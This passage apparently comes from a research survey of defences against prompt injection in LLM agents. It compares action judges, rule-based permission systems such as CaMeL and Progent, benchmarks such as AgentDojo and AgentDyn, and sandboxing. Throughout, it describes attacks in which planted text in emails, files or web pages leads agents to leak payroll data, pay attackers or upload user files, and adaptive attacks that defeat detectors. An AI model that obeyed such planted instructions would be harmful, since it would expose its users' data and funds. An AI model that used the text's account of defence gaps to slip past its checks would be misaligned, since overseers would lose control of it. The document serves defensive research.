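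In a harder test, He and colleagues gave an attacker full knowledge of the defence and 200 attempts at each of 61 cases. The attacker succeeded in 4 cases with Gemini and 6 with Llama. The researchers ran the same test on PromptArmor, which uses a language model to remove injected instructions from text before the agent reads it. PromptArmor had stopped every fixed attack in these cases, but the adaptive attacker beat it in 18 with Gemini and 25 with Llama. This is some of the better evidence for checking actions, because the two defences looked equally good until the attacker could adapt.

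All the successful attacks on AttriGuard aimed to make the agent visit a certain website. The attacker only needed to mention that more information was available there. Visiting the site then looked like a sensible way to help with the user's task, so the agent still made the call in the second run.

AttriGuard has trouble with the same kind of task as Agent-Sentry. If a user asks an agent to complete a to-do list that an attacker can edit, the user has let the attacker choose what the agent does, and an injected item looks like part of the task. Its evaluation excluded such tasks, along with attacks that involve no tool call, which removed 62 of 944 attack cases. An instruction to do whatever the auditor's email asks would fall into the excluded group.

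They also tried letting the agent act on the rewritten text, without a second run to check its calls. In this test, which used GPT-4.1-mini and one style of attack, no attacks succeeded with either method, so rewriting the text was enough to stop them. But when there was no attack, the agent completed only 61.8% of tasks, compared with 70.6% under the normal version of AttriGuard, which uses the rewritten text only for the check.

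### Harm that builds up over several calls

Most of these judges evaluate one call at a time, so an attacker can spread the harm across calls that each look acceptable. Agent C might open the payroll file for a legitimate report, copy the figures into a note, and later attach the note to an email. A judge that sees only the last call would need to know what the note contains to detect the leak.

Agent-Sentry covers part of this problem by looking at the order of calls. Forwarding an email and deleting one are each normal, but forwarding an email and then deleting it may be an attempt to hide a theft. One of its hand-written patterns gives a warning if one action follows another in a way that never occurred in earlier honest runs, which could also happen when a user asks for something new. Agent-Sentry labels values as trusted or untrusted based on who could have written them, not how confidential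 they are, so the labels wouldn't show that C's note contains salaries.

STARS includes the agent's earlier actions in its score, but the evidence that this helps is weak. On the data that Zhang and colleagues used for tuning, leaving out these actions reduced the rank correlation between predicted and actual risk from 0.130 to 0.098 but slightly raised the AUPRC, from 0.231 to 0.234.

AttriGuard's second run keeps the agent's earlier actions fixed so that small differences in planning don't cause false alarms. This could help an attacker who works in stages. Once the agent has visited the attacker's website, the second run keeps that visit fixed and tests only the next call. He and colleagues counted the visit itself as a successful attack, so their result doesn't show whether text on the website could have led the agent to take further actions.

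### Separating context from other changes

To measure the effect of context, researchers need to change only what a judge knows. Zhang and colleagues came closest by running the same scorer with and without evidence from the agent's run. With the evidence, the AUPRC rose by only 0.006, although the 45 calls ranked riskiest contained six more dangerous ones. Jing and colleagues controlled the action carefully, so they can show that some judges respond correctly to changes in authorisation, but they didn't compare each judge with a version that lacked the authorisation records.

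The other systems change several things at once, so their results don't show how much the task or the pending action contributed. AgentWatcher selects passages, applies written rules and uses a judge trained on 20,000 examples, while Agent-Sentry adds a trained classifier and a list of known values. For AttriGuard, He and colleagues report no stable improvement from giving its language model tool documentation and more of the agent's history.

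Comparing results across papers doesn't solve this, because the same detector can perform very differently from one paper to another. Wang and colleagues report that task completion on AgentDojo fell from 73% to 71% with PIGuard, while He and colleagues, using Gemini, report a fall from 57.6% to 34.8% with the same detector on nearly the same tasks. A developer who read only one of these papers could conclude either that PIGuard barely affects legitimate work or that it stops more than a third of it.

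## Agent benchmarks of systems that restrict actions by rule

Most systems that judge an agent's pending actions are language models, so an attacker can try to mislead the judge as well as the agent. Some researchers instead leave the final decision to ordinary software, which checks each tool call against rules about tools, recipients and where data came from. This software doesn't have to decide whether an email is manipulative, but it can still block legitimate work. Researchers therefore test these systems in a complete agent and measure both how many attacks succeed and how many of the user's tasks the agent completes.

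### How AgentDojo measures attacks and useful work

*AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) is the best-known benchmark of this kind. It simulates four environments, each with its own tools, data and tasks.

| Environment | Tools | User tasks | Attacker's goals | Example of a user task | Example of an attacker's goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Workspace | 24 | 40 | 6 | Count today's appointments | Get a security code by email |
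| Slack | 11 | 21 | 5 | Invite Dora, whose address is on her website | Send a colleague a phishing link |
| Travel | 28 | 20 | 7 | Book the cheapest top-rated hotel in London | Book the most expensive hotel in Paris |
| Banking | 11 | 16 | 9 | Pay the bill in a file | Send the attacker as much money as possible |

Each test case pairs one user task with one attacker's goal from the same environment, which gives 629 cases. The benchmark plants the attacker's text where the agent will read it, such as in an email, a file or a web page. When the agent finishes, ordinary code inspects the simulated accounts to check whether it completed the user's task, such as paying a bill, and whether it carried out the attacker's goal, such as sending the attacker money. Debenedetti and colleagues avoided using a language model as the grader because a planted instruction could mislead the grader too.

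The benchmark reports how many of the 97 user tasks the agent completes without an attack, how many it completes under attack without harmful side effects, and the attack success rate. If the agent pays a user's bill but also pays the attacker, the case counts as a successful attack, not a completed task.

In 2024, every model completed less than 66% of the tasks even without an attack, and the standard attack succeeded against GPT-4o in up to 47.7% of cases. The attack success rate depended heavily on the environment and the attacker's goal. Attacks on GPT-4o succeeded 92% of the time in the Slack environment, where attackers control much of what the agent reads. They never succeeded when the goal was both to book an expensive hotel and to email out the user's personal details.

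Those scores are now out of date. *Ajar* (Sharma, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports that an agent running on Claude Sonnet 4.5 with no defence completed 86% to 88% of the tasks, and that AgentDojo's standard attack no longer succeeded against it. But not all newer models resist attacks. *AGENTCAP* (Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao, 2026) found that attacks succeeded in 33.2% of cases against GPT-5.4 with its reasoning switched off. A low attack success rate is therefore weak evidence that a defence works unless the same model obeys the attacks without it.

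Debenedetti and colleagues also tested a simple restriction in which the agent chose the tools it needed for the task before reading any outside text, and the system disabled the rest. This cut attack success to 7.5%, because many of the user tasks only require reading, while the attacks require changing or sending something. If Agent C's user asked only for a summary, C would lose its mail-sending tool before opening the payroll email. But in 17% of the test cases, the tools for the user's task were also enough for the attack. C would likewise keep the tools the attack needs whenever its user asked for help with the audit.

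### What other benchmarks leave out

InjecAgent has 1,054 attack cases, more than AgentDojo, but it gives the model a single tool output that already contains the planted text, so the model doesn't have to plan a task or find the information itself. Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao had to construct 51 attack-free cases from its 17 user tasks to measure ordinary usefulness. Agent Security Bench also tests isolated steps, with about three tools per task. It combines security and usefulness into one score, which can make it hard to see how much of one a defence gave up for the other.

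In *AgentDyn*, Li, Wen and colleagues (2026) argue that even AgentDojo is too predictable. By their count, only 6 of its 97 tasks require the agent to change its plan after reading something, and the outside text the agent reads rarely contains instructions it should follow. A defence can therefore score well by fixing the plan at the start and ignoring all later instructions.

The AgentDyn benchmark has 60 tasks in shopping, software projects and daily life, with 560 attack cases. Its tasks take 7.1 steps on average, compared with 3.5 in AgentDojo, and the agent has 33 tools instead of 20. Every task includes at least one helpful third-party instruction that the agent must follow to finish, such as an instruction on a checkout page to log in first. The honest auditor's email poses the same problem, since C has to do what a stranger asks to do what its user wants.

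### Keeping strangers' text away from the plan

Systems that restrict actions by rule differ mainly in how much influence they allow outside text. In *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025) propose a strict principle, similar to the Biba rule about reading low-integrity data: once an agent has read untrusted input, that input should not be able to trigger a consequential action. They doubt that general-purpose agents built on current language models can offer reliable guarantees, so they recommend giving up some generality.

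One of their patterns lets outside text affect only the answer to a narrow question. Suppose an agent must find this month's invoices and email them to the accounts department. A separate model reads each file and may answer only yes or no to whether it is an invoice. A malicious file can be wrongly included, but its author could have achieved that with a fake invoice. The file can't make the agent open other files or change the recipient.

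CaMeL, a 2025 system whose code Google Research released, takes this separation further. Suppose C's user writes, "Send the auditors the payroll file they ask for." CaMeL would handle the request in four steps:

1. **A planner writes a program.** The planner is a language model that sees the user's request but not the email. Its program might find the auditors' latest message, extract the month and the reply address, open that month's payroll file and send it.
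2. **A second model reads the email.** This model has no tools. It can return a month and an address, which the program stores as variables. The planner never sees what they contain.
3. **An interpreter tracks the values.** The interpreter is ordinary software that runs the program. It records where each value came from and who may read it, so it knows that the address came from an outsider's email and that the file contains confidential salaries. CaMeL's developers call these records capabilities, though they are labels on data and not the tickets that Saltzer and Schroeder described.
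4. **A policy check runs before each call.** When the program tries to send the file, the interpreter compares the records with the developer's policy. A sensible policy would refuse to send salaries to an address that a stranger supplied, or would ask the user first.

If the user had asked only for a summary, the program would contain no call to send mail, and nothing in the email could add one. If the planner's program had instead looked up the auditors' address in the company's contacts, the policy could have allowed the message. A thief's email might then influence which month's file goes to the real auditors, but it could not change the recipient.

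The system would refuse an honest auditor who writes from a new address, just as it would refuse the thief. If the email asks C to upload the file through the auditors' website, the program has no step for that, because the planner wrote the program before anyone knew about the website.

Narisetty and colleagues report that CaMeL completed 77% of AgentDojo's tasks with OpenAI's o3 model, compared with 84% for the undefended agent, and that none of the attacks it was designed to stop succeeded. CaMeL used 2.82 times as many input tokens and 2.73 times as many output tokens as the undefended agent. The drop in task completion can be larger with newer models. When Sharma and colleagues ran CaMeL on Claude Sonnet 5, completion fell from 86.6% to 64.9%. With the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, it fell only from 77.3% to 73.2%, so the stronger model completed fewer tasks than the smaller one under CaMeL.

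CaMeL's guarantee also has gaps that its developers acknowledge. They demonstrated two ways a program can leak information without sending the protected value itself. The guarantee also excludes attacks whose only result is text, so a false summary of the payroll email could still reach the user.

FIDES, another system from 2025, gives data two labels, one for trustworthiness and one for confidentiality. The labels stay with the data as the agent works, and ordinary software checks them before a consequential call. In the earlier example of C copying salaries into a note, the note would still carry the payroll label when C emailed it, provided that every tool involved preserved the label. FIDES is the deployed system mentioned earlier that treats unlabelled text as trusted, so a forgotten label removes the protection. Narisetty and colleagues list no headline figure for FIDES's overhead,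 so it can't be compared with CaMeL's.

### Progent's rules for each call

Progent (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) restricts only the calls an agent can make and doesn't hide outside text from it. Its policy is made of rules that name a tool and the details it may receive. If C's user asked it to send this month's payroll file to the auditors, the policy might allow C to open that one file and to email the auditors' address on record. A message to any other address would match no rule, so Progent would block it.

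A language model writes the first policy from the user's request and proposes changes as the agent learns more. Some tasks require such changes. In an example from Shi and colleagues, a user asks an agent to carry out a to-do list that Alice has emailed. At first, the agent has permission only to find Alice's message. One item on the list is to post a summary of recent emails to Slack, so the agent then needs permission to read those emails and post the summary. One of the emails contains a planted request to forward the whole inbox to a stranger, and that request reaches the agent through the same kind of tool output as Alice's honest one.

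Progent compares each proposed policy with the current one using a solver, a program that settles logical questions exactly. If the new policy only removes permissions, it takes effect at once, but if it adds any, it needs approval. A manipulated policy writer therefore can't give the agent more permissions unnoticed. In AgentDojo, only 6% of the updates needed approval.

This leaves the difficult decision to the approver. A developer can have Progent refuse every addition, which would leave Alice's list undone, or approve every addition, which removes the protection. A person can tell the two requests apart in this example, but would find it harder if a thief posing as the auditor asked C for a plausible file. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) also warns that planted text may lead Progent's updates to loosen its restrictions, and notes that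 Progent doesn't cover attacks on the agent's written answers.

Shi and colleagues report that attacks on AgentDojo succeeded 39.9% of the time without Progent and 1.0% of the time with it. On Agent Security Bench, the rate fell from 70.3% to 3.9%. The agents remained about as useful on both benchmarks.

### Permissions for one call and for one agent

AgentCap requires an agent to state its purpose before each call and obtain a signed token for a particular action on a particular resource. In the banking policy that Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao publish, a token for sending money works once, expires after 30 seconds and is available only if the agent has checked the balance first. The stated purpose limits the token to uses that the developer approved, but it isn't evidence of honesty, because the model supplies it.

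The developer also marks some details as protected, such as the recipient of a payment. AgentCap refuses a protected value that appeared only in untrusted text, but accepts it if it also appears in a trusted source. For the payroll email, C could write to the auditors' address given in the user's request, but not to one that only the stranger supplied. A policy can also prevent an agent from holding two tokens at once, such as one for payroll and one for outside mail, though C would need both for a real audit.

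Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao tested AgentCap on a later version of AgentDojo with 949 attack cases. Attack success fell from 45.6% to 5.1% with GPT-4o and from 33.2% to zero with GPT-5.4. Without attacks, AgentCap reduced the share of tasks completed by 3.1 percentage points with GPT-4o and 7.2 with GPT-5.4. On InjecAgent, attack success fell from 23.2% to 8.6% with GPT-4o and from 12.0% to zero with GPT-5.4, but the reduction in completed tasks with GPT-4o was larger, at 11.7 points.

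The attacks that still succeeded exploited gaps in the rules. Some only changed the agent's written answer. Others used details that the policy didn't protect, or planted a protected value in a field that nobody had labelled as untrusted. Policies can also block actions they should allow. A program that AgentCap uses to check policies found a customer service policy under which the agent could never delete a customer's record, because the conditions for the permission contradicted each other.

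AgentCap also completed more attack-free tasks than Progent in the same tests, 78.4% compared with 68.0% when both used GPT-4o. However, the setup favoured AgentCap. Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao wrote its policies by hand from the benchmark's own tools and task descriptions, although they did not change them once testing began, whereas Progent's model had to write a new policy for each request. Much of the difference may come from who wrote the rules. Each figure comes from a single run.

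Bouras and colleagues tested whether it helps to give agents that work together different permissions. In their coding system, one agent coordinates the repair of a faulty program, another runs the tests, a third edits the code and a fourth checks the result. A model that sees only the user's request and the names of the project's files predicts which permissions the whole task will need. Ordinary software sets these as an upper limit before any agent opens a file, and gives each agent only its own part of those permissions.

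One study planted instructions in five kinds of project text and did 75 repair runs with these attacks under each of four permission arrangements. The planted action went ahead in 47 of the 75 runs when every agent had the user's full rights, and in 46 when a fixed list banned familiar dangers such as deleting everything. The list barely helped because the planted instructions were for ordinary but unwanted project work. A policy written for the task but shared by all the agents reduced the number to 33, and separate permissions for each agent reduced it to 3.

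The shared policy failed because some agent had to be able to edit the code, so the policy also let an agent that had just read a poisoned test report edit it. With separate permissions, the agent that ran the tests could read the report and propose the edit, but only the editing agent could make it. According to the log, agents still proposed the planted action in 34 of the 75 runs, so the permissions stopped most of these attacks after the model had already been manipulated.

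With separate permissions, the agents finished 68 of the 75 repairs, the same number as under the shared policy and only four fewer than with full rights. But the average run took 316 seconds instead of 145, partly because agents kept retrying calls the system had refused. The experiment used one small model and five short Python repairs. A larger job would need more permissions, so the first model would have more chances to predict them wrongly, as it did in two of the seven failed repairs.

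### When the agent can't plan ahead

AgentDyn tests both text detectors and restrictions on actions with the same model and attacks. The table gives Li and colleagues' results with GPT-4o. ProtectAI v2, PIGuard and Prompt Guard 2 screen text. The tool filter is the restriction from AgentDojo, and DRIFT writes a plan and then checks departures from it. Meta SecAlign is a separate model trained to follow the user instead of instructions in outside text.

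| Defence | Tasks completed, no attack | Tasks completed under attack | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 53.3% | 55.5% | 37.8% |
| ProtectAI v2 | 0.0% | 0.6% | 0.9% |
| PIGuard | 10.0% | 1.5% | 1.7% |
| Prompt Guard 2 | 60.0% | 20.8% | 27.2% |
| Tool filter | 8.3% | 4.9% | 4.2% |
| CaMeL | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Progent | 6.7% | 5.8% | 1.7% |
| DRIFT | 30.0% | 27.1% | 0.8% |
| Meta SecAlign 70B | 55.0% | 53.4% | 9.0% |

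Both the detectors and the systems that restrict actions by rule performed poorly. ProtectAI v2 and PIGuard flagged helpful instructions as attacks. Prompt Guard 2 let those instructions through but also missed most attacks. When it did catch one, the system discarded the whole tool output, including information the agent needed. CaMeL and the tool filter committed to a plan too early. According to Li and colleagues, Progent had trouble assigning permissions among so many tools, and its mistakes accumulated until it had blocked nearly everything useful.

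The low attack success rates of CaMeL and Progent are therefore weak evidence here, since their agents could do so little of anything, including harm. DRIFT is a more meaningful comparison for the detectors. It kept about half of the undefended agent's useful work under attack and still stopped nearly every attack, which no text screen in the table did. Meta SecAlign kept far more useful work but let through 9% of attacks. That tradeoff might be acceptable for Agent A but probably not for Agent C, which could do 20,000 units of harm.

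*AutoDojo* (2026) sorts the same 60 tasks by how much the user's request leaves open. The request leaves the action open in 12 tasks, leaves only some details open in 30, and specifies everything in 18. A fixed program might be expected to complete some of those 18, yet CaMeL scored zero. It could have failed on the unplanned step that Li and colleagues built into every task. Missing policies may be another reason, since the *AutoDojo* team left CaMeL out of its own AgentDyn tests, saying that each environment would need extensive policies written for it.

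Li and colleagues also told the agents to finish every task without asking the user to confirm anything. This keeps the test automatic, but real users could approve some of the steps that stopped these systems. AgentDyn therefore measures only how well the defences work when they can't ask a user about a doubtful step.

### Attackers who know the defence

Almost all of these results come from attacks written before the defence existed. Narisetty and colleagues warn that text detectors and specially trained models once looked just as strong on fixed attacks. When other researchers adapted their attacks to twelve published defences, mostly of those kinds, the attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the twelve. Systems that restrict actions by rule have not faced a comparable independent test.

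Narisetty and colleagues ran a small initial test of Progent. They used Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, both as the agent and to write Progent's policies. The test covered eight user tasks from each of three AgentDojo environments, and they repeated it three times. Besides the standard attack, they tried one designed to make the model write a policy that allowed the harmful call.

| | Undefended, standard attack | Progent, standard attack | Progent, adapted attack |
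|---|---|---|---|
| Attack success, banking | 19.0% | 1.9% | 3.7% |
| Attack success, Slack | 58.3% | 10.8% | 4.2% |
| Attack success, workspace | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Attack success, average | 25.8% | 4.2% | 2.6% |
| User tasks completed under attack, average | 45.2% | 27.1% | 25.8% |

The adapted attack did no better overall than the standard one, succeeding 2.6% of the time compared with 4.2%. Shi and colleagues found much the same with GPT-4o, where their own adapted attacks succeeded about 0.5% to 4.2% of the time. Narisetty and colleagues suspect that the milder wording meant for the policy writer was also less likely to mislead the agent. The lower success rate in their test may therefore reflect a weak attack, and it doesn't mean that Progent becomes stronger when attackers know about it.

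The workspace figures don't show whether Progent works, because the model ignored every attack there even without it. In the case examined, the user wanted a summary of the day's appointments, and the model read the planted instruction and then gave the summary. Attacks worked better when the task already involved sending money or posting messages. Two agents with the same tools may therefore differ in s, the chance that manipulation succeeds, because their users ask for different things.

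Rules may hold up better than classifiers because rewording an email can change a classifier's score but can't add a stranger's address to an approved list. The attacker has to change the list, find an approved action that does the same damage, or persuade whoever grants exceptions. Narisetty and colleagues tested one way of changing the list. They did not test attacks that use only approved actions, which they name as the next experiment. C would be exposed to such an attack whenever its rules allowed more than its user intended, as in the earlier case of the ten years of payroll files.

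### How much unneeded privilege the rules leave open

Attack success reveals this excess only if an attack happens to use it. Sharma and colleagues built Ajar to measure it directly. At each point in AgentDojo's user tasks, Ajar checks whether a defence would allow various calls that the task doesn't need. No agent runs during this test, so a model's own tendency to ignore attacks can't improve a defence's results.

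Suppose a landlord's notice raises the user's monthly rent from 1,100 to 1,200, so the agent needs to change the standing payment to 1,200. Ajar also tests changes to 12,000, 0 and 0.01. Progent would have allowed all four amounts. CaMeL refused all four, including the correct one, presumably because the new rent came from a file that an attacker could have written. Permission Assistant, a system in which a language model compares each call with the user's request, got all four right.

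Ajar weights each unneeded call by the harm it could do. The weights range from 1, for a read or draft that affects only the user and can be undone, to 27, for an irreversible payment or an irreversible action that affects somebody else. The main score is the weighted share of unneeded calls that the defence allows. The weights serve the same purpose as H in the threshold formula. When Sharma and colleagues changed the weights, the systems' ranking stayed broadly the same.

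In the table, Claude Sonnet 5 wrote the policies or made the decisions. AC4A is another system that writes a policy for each task. Auto mode is a setting in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, that judges calls without asking the user. The third column counts the benchmark's attacks for which the system would have allowed every call the attack needed.

| System | Unneeded privilege left open | Attacks it would have allowed | Tasks completed without it | Tasks completed with it |
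|---|---|---|---|---|
| Permission Assistant | 8.1% | 25 of 609 | 85.6% | 74.2% |
| CaMeL | 9.0% | 16 of 609 | 86.6% | 64.9% |
| Progent | 10.3% | 34 of 609 | 87.6% | 87.6% |
| AC4A | 11.1% | 46 of 609 | 85.6% | 50.5% |
| Claude Code's auto mode | 30.1% | 74 of 581 | 92.4% | 89.0% |

For comparison, a list that allowed the right tools with any details would leave 35.5% open, and one that also specified the right details would leave 0.2%. The first four systems are much tighter than rules about tool names alone, while auto mode is only somewhat tighter. None of the five comes close to granting only what the task needs.

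Systems that block more legitimate work don't consistently have tighter permissions. Progent and AC4A left almost the same amount of privilege open, yet the agent completed 37 percentage points fewer tasks with AC4A. The first four systems can't be ranked by leakage because their margins of error overlap. In 73% of the tests, Sharma and colleagues had to judge for themselves whether a task needed a call, because AgentDojo's checks could confirm this only in the rest. Open privilege gives an attacker an opportunity but doesn't mean an attack succeeded, so their study can't show that a tighter system stopped an attack that a looser one let through.

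Ajar does provide a fairly clean test of whether a system should take account of what the agent has read so far. Sharma and colleagues ran Progent once as designed, updating its policy as the agent read, and once with its first policy frozen. Freezing the policy raised unneeded privilege from 10.3% to 16.1%, while the share of necessary calls Progent allowed barely changed, from 90.2% to 88.8%. Once the agent had found the right standing payment, for example, an updated rule could limit the agent to that payment.

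The same tests show how much these systems rely on language models. Across repeated runs with identical inputs, the five systems gave the same answers on only 91% to 98% of calls. Progent's software always gives the same verdict under the same policy, but a model writes a new policy for each task. That policy may differ when a user repeats a request, so Progent could allow a call the first time and block it the second.

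That dependence may explain why estimates of Progent's cost disagree so widely:

| Test | Agent's model | Tasks completed without Progent | Tasks completed with Progent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sharma and colleagues, AgentDojo | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 87.6% | 87.6% |
| Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao, AgentDojo | GPT-4o | About 81% | 68.0% |
| Narisetty and colleagues, part of AgentDojo, under attack | Qwen2.5-7B | 45.2% | 27.1% |
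| Li and colleagues, AgentDyn | GPT-4o | 53.3% | 6.7% |

In the first test, the much newer Claude Sonnet 5 wrote the policies. When Sharma and colleagues had Claude Haiku 4.5 write them instead, with the same agent, completion fell to 82.5%. Better policy writers seem to reduce the loss in completion, at least on tasks as predictable as AgentDojo's. Nobody in these studies tried Claude Sonnet 5 as the policy writer on AgentDyn, where Progent reduced completion the most. A developer can find out how much Progent would reduce a particular agent's completion rate by running the agent's ordinary tasks with and without it. This requires no attacks, but the tasks need to include some in which the agent has to follow a stranger's instructions.

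## Experiments with sandboxes and reduced permissions

Progent, CaMeL and similar systems check each tool call before it runs. But an approved command may start a program that opens files or contacts websites without making another tool call. A sandbox is an isolated environment that limits which files, networks and credentials an agent and the programs it starts can reach. These limits apply whether the agent is following a planted instruction, obeying a careless user or making its own mistake.

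### What a sandbox restricts

Anthropic's *Sandboxing* describes the limits on commands that Claude Code runs on a user's computer. By default, a command can read most files on the computer but can change files only in the folder where the user is working. The operating system blocks changes elsewhere, and any process the command starts has the same limits. Network traffic goes through a proxy, a program outside the sandbox that connects only to approved domains. If a command tries to reach a new domain, the user decides whether to allow it.

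Keeping credentials outside the sandbox prevents a manipulated agent from revealing them. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025) describes a version of Claude Code that runs on remote servers and never receives the user's GitHub password or token. Instead, it has a limited credential that works only with a proxy. When the agent uploads code, the proxy checks the request, including which branch of the project it would change, and then attaches the real token.

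Developers can build these limits in several ways:

| Type of sandbox | What separates the agent from the rest of the computer |
|---|---|
| Operating-system rules | The computer's own operating system refuses access to certain files and networks |
| Container | The agent gets its own view of files, processes and networks, but usually shares the operating system's core, the kernel |
| Virtual machine | The agent runs in a separate operating system with its own kernel, files and processes |

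A virtual machine gives the strongest separation, but it takes more work to set up and longer to start. The choice of what to put inside the sandbox matters as much as the type of sandbox. Anthropic's *Choose a sandbox environment* explains that Claude Code's built-in sandbox covers only shell commands, while the connectors that link Claude Code to other services run outside it. If Agent C sent mail through such a connector, limits on its commands wouldn't stop the payroll email. Running all of C in a virtual machine might not stop it either, because C would still need access to the mail service, which would send any message C submitted. The mail service itself would have to restrict the recipients to block the email.

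### How the limits change the harm Agent C could do

A sandbox can reduce H, the harm done if manipulation succeeds, but it doesn't affect whether an email is manipulative. The table uses the same invented values as before, with a false alarm counted as a loss of 1 unit and manipulation succeeding half the time.

| Limits on C | Worst remaining harm | H | Threshold for a flag |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Sends everyone's salary to a stranger | 20,000 | About 0.0001 |
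| Can send mail only to colleagues | Sends everyone's salary to all staff | 2,000 | About 0.001 |
| Can't open payroll | Forwards the user's other mail to a stranger | 200 | About 0.01 |
| Both of these | Misleads the payroll clerk | 20 | About 0.09 |
| Can't open payroll or send mail | Writes a misleading summary | 2 | 0.5 |

UT Austin's *Prompt injection and the lethal trifecta*, a set of teaching slides, explains why removing one permission can help so much. The "lethal trifecta" is Simon Willison's name for the combination of private data, untrusted content and a way to send information out. An attacker needs all three to steal data. Agent C has to read strangers' mail to do its job, so its developer would have to remove either its access to private data or its ability to send information out.

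Narrowing a permission doesn't always reduce the harm much. For example, a credential limited to one month's payroll still exposes everyone's salary. Limits on processes also make little difference for C unless it can run commands.

Some harms remain possible in any sandbox that lets the agent do useful work. C could still write a false summary. It could also delete messages from an inbox it has permission to organise, though a backup could restore them.

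Data can also leak through an approved destination. Claude Cowork, Anthropic's agent for office work, has to contact Anthropic's own servers. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* describes a flaw, since fixed, in which a planted file led the agent to upload a user's files to an attacker's account on those servers. The proxy allowed the upload because it checked only the destination. Anthropic changed the proxy to accept only requests with the session's own credential, and now assumes that approving a domain gives the agent access to everything the domain offers. Anthropic had written the faulty proxy itself, while the standard virtual machine software worked as intended. This fits Anderson's argument for making the component that enforces a policy small enough to test thoroughly.

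### Separating an agent's apps

A sandbox around a whole agent doesn't protect its apps from one another. *IsolateGPT* (Wu, Roesner and colleagues, 2024), an early attempt to solve this, gives each app its own isolated space and its own instance of the language model. A trusted central program, the hub, chooses the app for each request. Apps can exchange information only through the hub, in a fixed format and with the user's permission.

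Under this design, C's mail app could read the stranger's email but couldn't open the payroll file. It would have to request the data from the payroll app through the hub, and the user could refuse. A bad request would be harder to spot during a real audit, when requests for payroll data look normal.

Wu and colleagues compared IsolateGPT with a similar system whose apps shared one space. IsolateGPT protected against their attacks, which included attempts by one app to control another or steal its data. It also prevented accidents, such as a travel app receiving personal details the user had given to a symptom checker. Both systems had the same capabilities on a set of ordinary requests, and IsolateGPT added less than 30% overhead on about three-quarters of them. Some requests needed several apps to work together, so isolation doesn't have to prevent apps from cooperating.

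### Fewer permission prompts

Before the sandbox, Claude Code asked its user to approve nearly every change and command, and users became less attentive. With the sandbox, commands could run without approval as long as they stayed within its limits. Anthropic reports that this reduced permission prompts by 84%.

This figure is good evidence that a sandbox can make an agent less tiresome to supervise. Users may also read the remaining prompts more carefully, though Anthropic doesn't report whether they do. The figure doesn't measure how many attacks the sandbox stopped. Anthropic said in its 2025 announcement that sandboxing would fully isolate even a successful injection, but its later documentation warns that a sandbox with network access can still leak anything the agent can read, and that an agent allowed to edit a project can still damage it.

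### What security settings cost in completed work

*HarnessSecurity-Bench* (Zhu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) measured both the attacks and the completed work. It tested six harnesses, the software around a coding agent's model that supplies what the model reads and runs its tool calls. The six, which included Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex CLI, were tested on 23 programming tasks with the same model, GLM-5.2. The researchers planted misleading material in each task, but the agent could always finish the task without following it. In one task, maintenance notes presented deleting a queue of jobs as a necessary step in a repair.

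Where a harness allowed it, they ran each task ten times with a security setting on and ten times with it off. The full experiment had 2,500 runs. Afterwards, ordinary code checked files, databases and server records for signs that the work was completed or that the attack had its intended effects. The percentages below are shares of these checks, and one run could involve several checks.

| Setting | Work completed: off | Work completed: on | Attack effects: off | Attack effects: on |
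|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network isolation | 90.9% | 66.4% | 57.1% | 0.8% |
| Read-only mode | 69.8% | 35.8% | 8.3% | 0.8% |
| List of allowed commands | 99.2% | 97.7% | 98.1% | 50.0% |
| List of banned commands | 94.6% | 99.8% | 41.7% | 1.3% |
| Limits on file locations | 81.6% | 81.9% | 95.0% | 46.9% |
| Permissions for external tools | 73.3% | 73.9% | 82.2% | 54.2% |
| Treating the project as untrusted | 100.0% | 80.0% | 75.3% | 40.3% |
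| Filter for injected text (one harness) | 85.0% | 83.1% | 26.7% | 23.3% |
| Automatic approval | 77.1% | 95.4% | 29.2% | 95.6% |

Each setting had its own two to four tasks and its own attacks, so the table can't be used to rank the settings. A list of banned commands, for example, did well here against attacks that used those commands, but a similar list barely helped in the coding experiment by Bouras and colleagues.

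Network isolation stopped nearly every attack in the tasks tested, but it also blocked connections that the tasks needed. Those blocked connections accounted for 161 of the 162 lost checks, while results hardly changed for code that worked without the network. In one task, the agent had to install a software package from an online registry, and the installation also sent data to an attacker. With the network blocked, Claude Code couldn't install the package, and the attacker received nothing.

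Other limits did little harm to the agents' work because the tasks didn't require the blocked actions. A few limits improved the work. For example, the list of banned commands stopped agents from copying a secret signing key into a report. Without the list, some agents did this, which leaked the key and made the report unacceptable.

Settings with the same name can work differently. Limits on file locations reduced attack effects from 100% to zero in Codex CLI but left them at 97.5% in Claude Code. Treating the project as untrusted eliminated attack effects in Gemini CLI, but only because that harness would not start. The other four harnesses that could switch this setting on and off completed all their work, and attack effects fell from 75.8% to 50.4%.

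The last row of the table covers automatic approval, a setting that removes protection. Unlike Claude Code's auto mode, it simply skipped confirmation. When automatic approval was off, another language model answered the permission requests instead of a human, so the result doesn't show how well people would have judged them.

The filter for injected text is the closest thing in the study to context-free screening. It looked for known attack phrases and added warnings, but the number of successful attack checks fell only from 16 to 14 out of 60. Most of the planted text looked like routine project instructions, which a phrase list is poorly suited to detect. A trained classifier might have done better.

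*Security Risks in Tool-Enabled AI Agents* (Goel, 2026) also tested both kinds of protection, on a smaller scale. A GPT-5.1 agent did each of four tasks ten times without protection and ten times with it. Removing secret credentials from the agent's environment reduced unsafe runs from ten to none, and filtering injected instructions from files reduced them from nine to five. The agent finished every run of both tasks. But the experiment tested each protection on a different problem, so it can't show that removing credentials would have worked better than filtering against the same attack.

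### Testing which permissions a task needs

A developer could avoid much of the lost work by removing only the permissions a task doesn't need. *Aletheia* (Shi, Chen and colleagues, 2026) presents a way to find some of these permissions by experiment. It examines the instruction files that tell coding agents how to work on a project. An attacker can add an instruction to such a file, for example to upload a project archive before making any changes.

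Aletheia tests an instruction file in four steps:

1. A language model lists the permissions the file asks for. The upload needs permission to read the archive, run a transfer program and connect to the attacker's server.
2. An agent does a programming task in a sandbox with all these permissions, and software tests the result.
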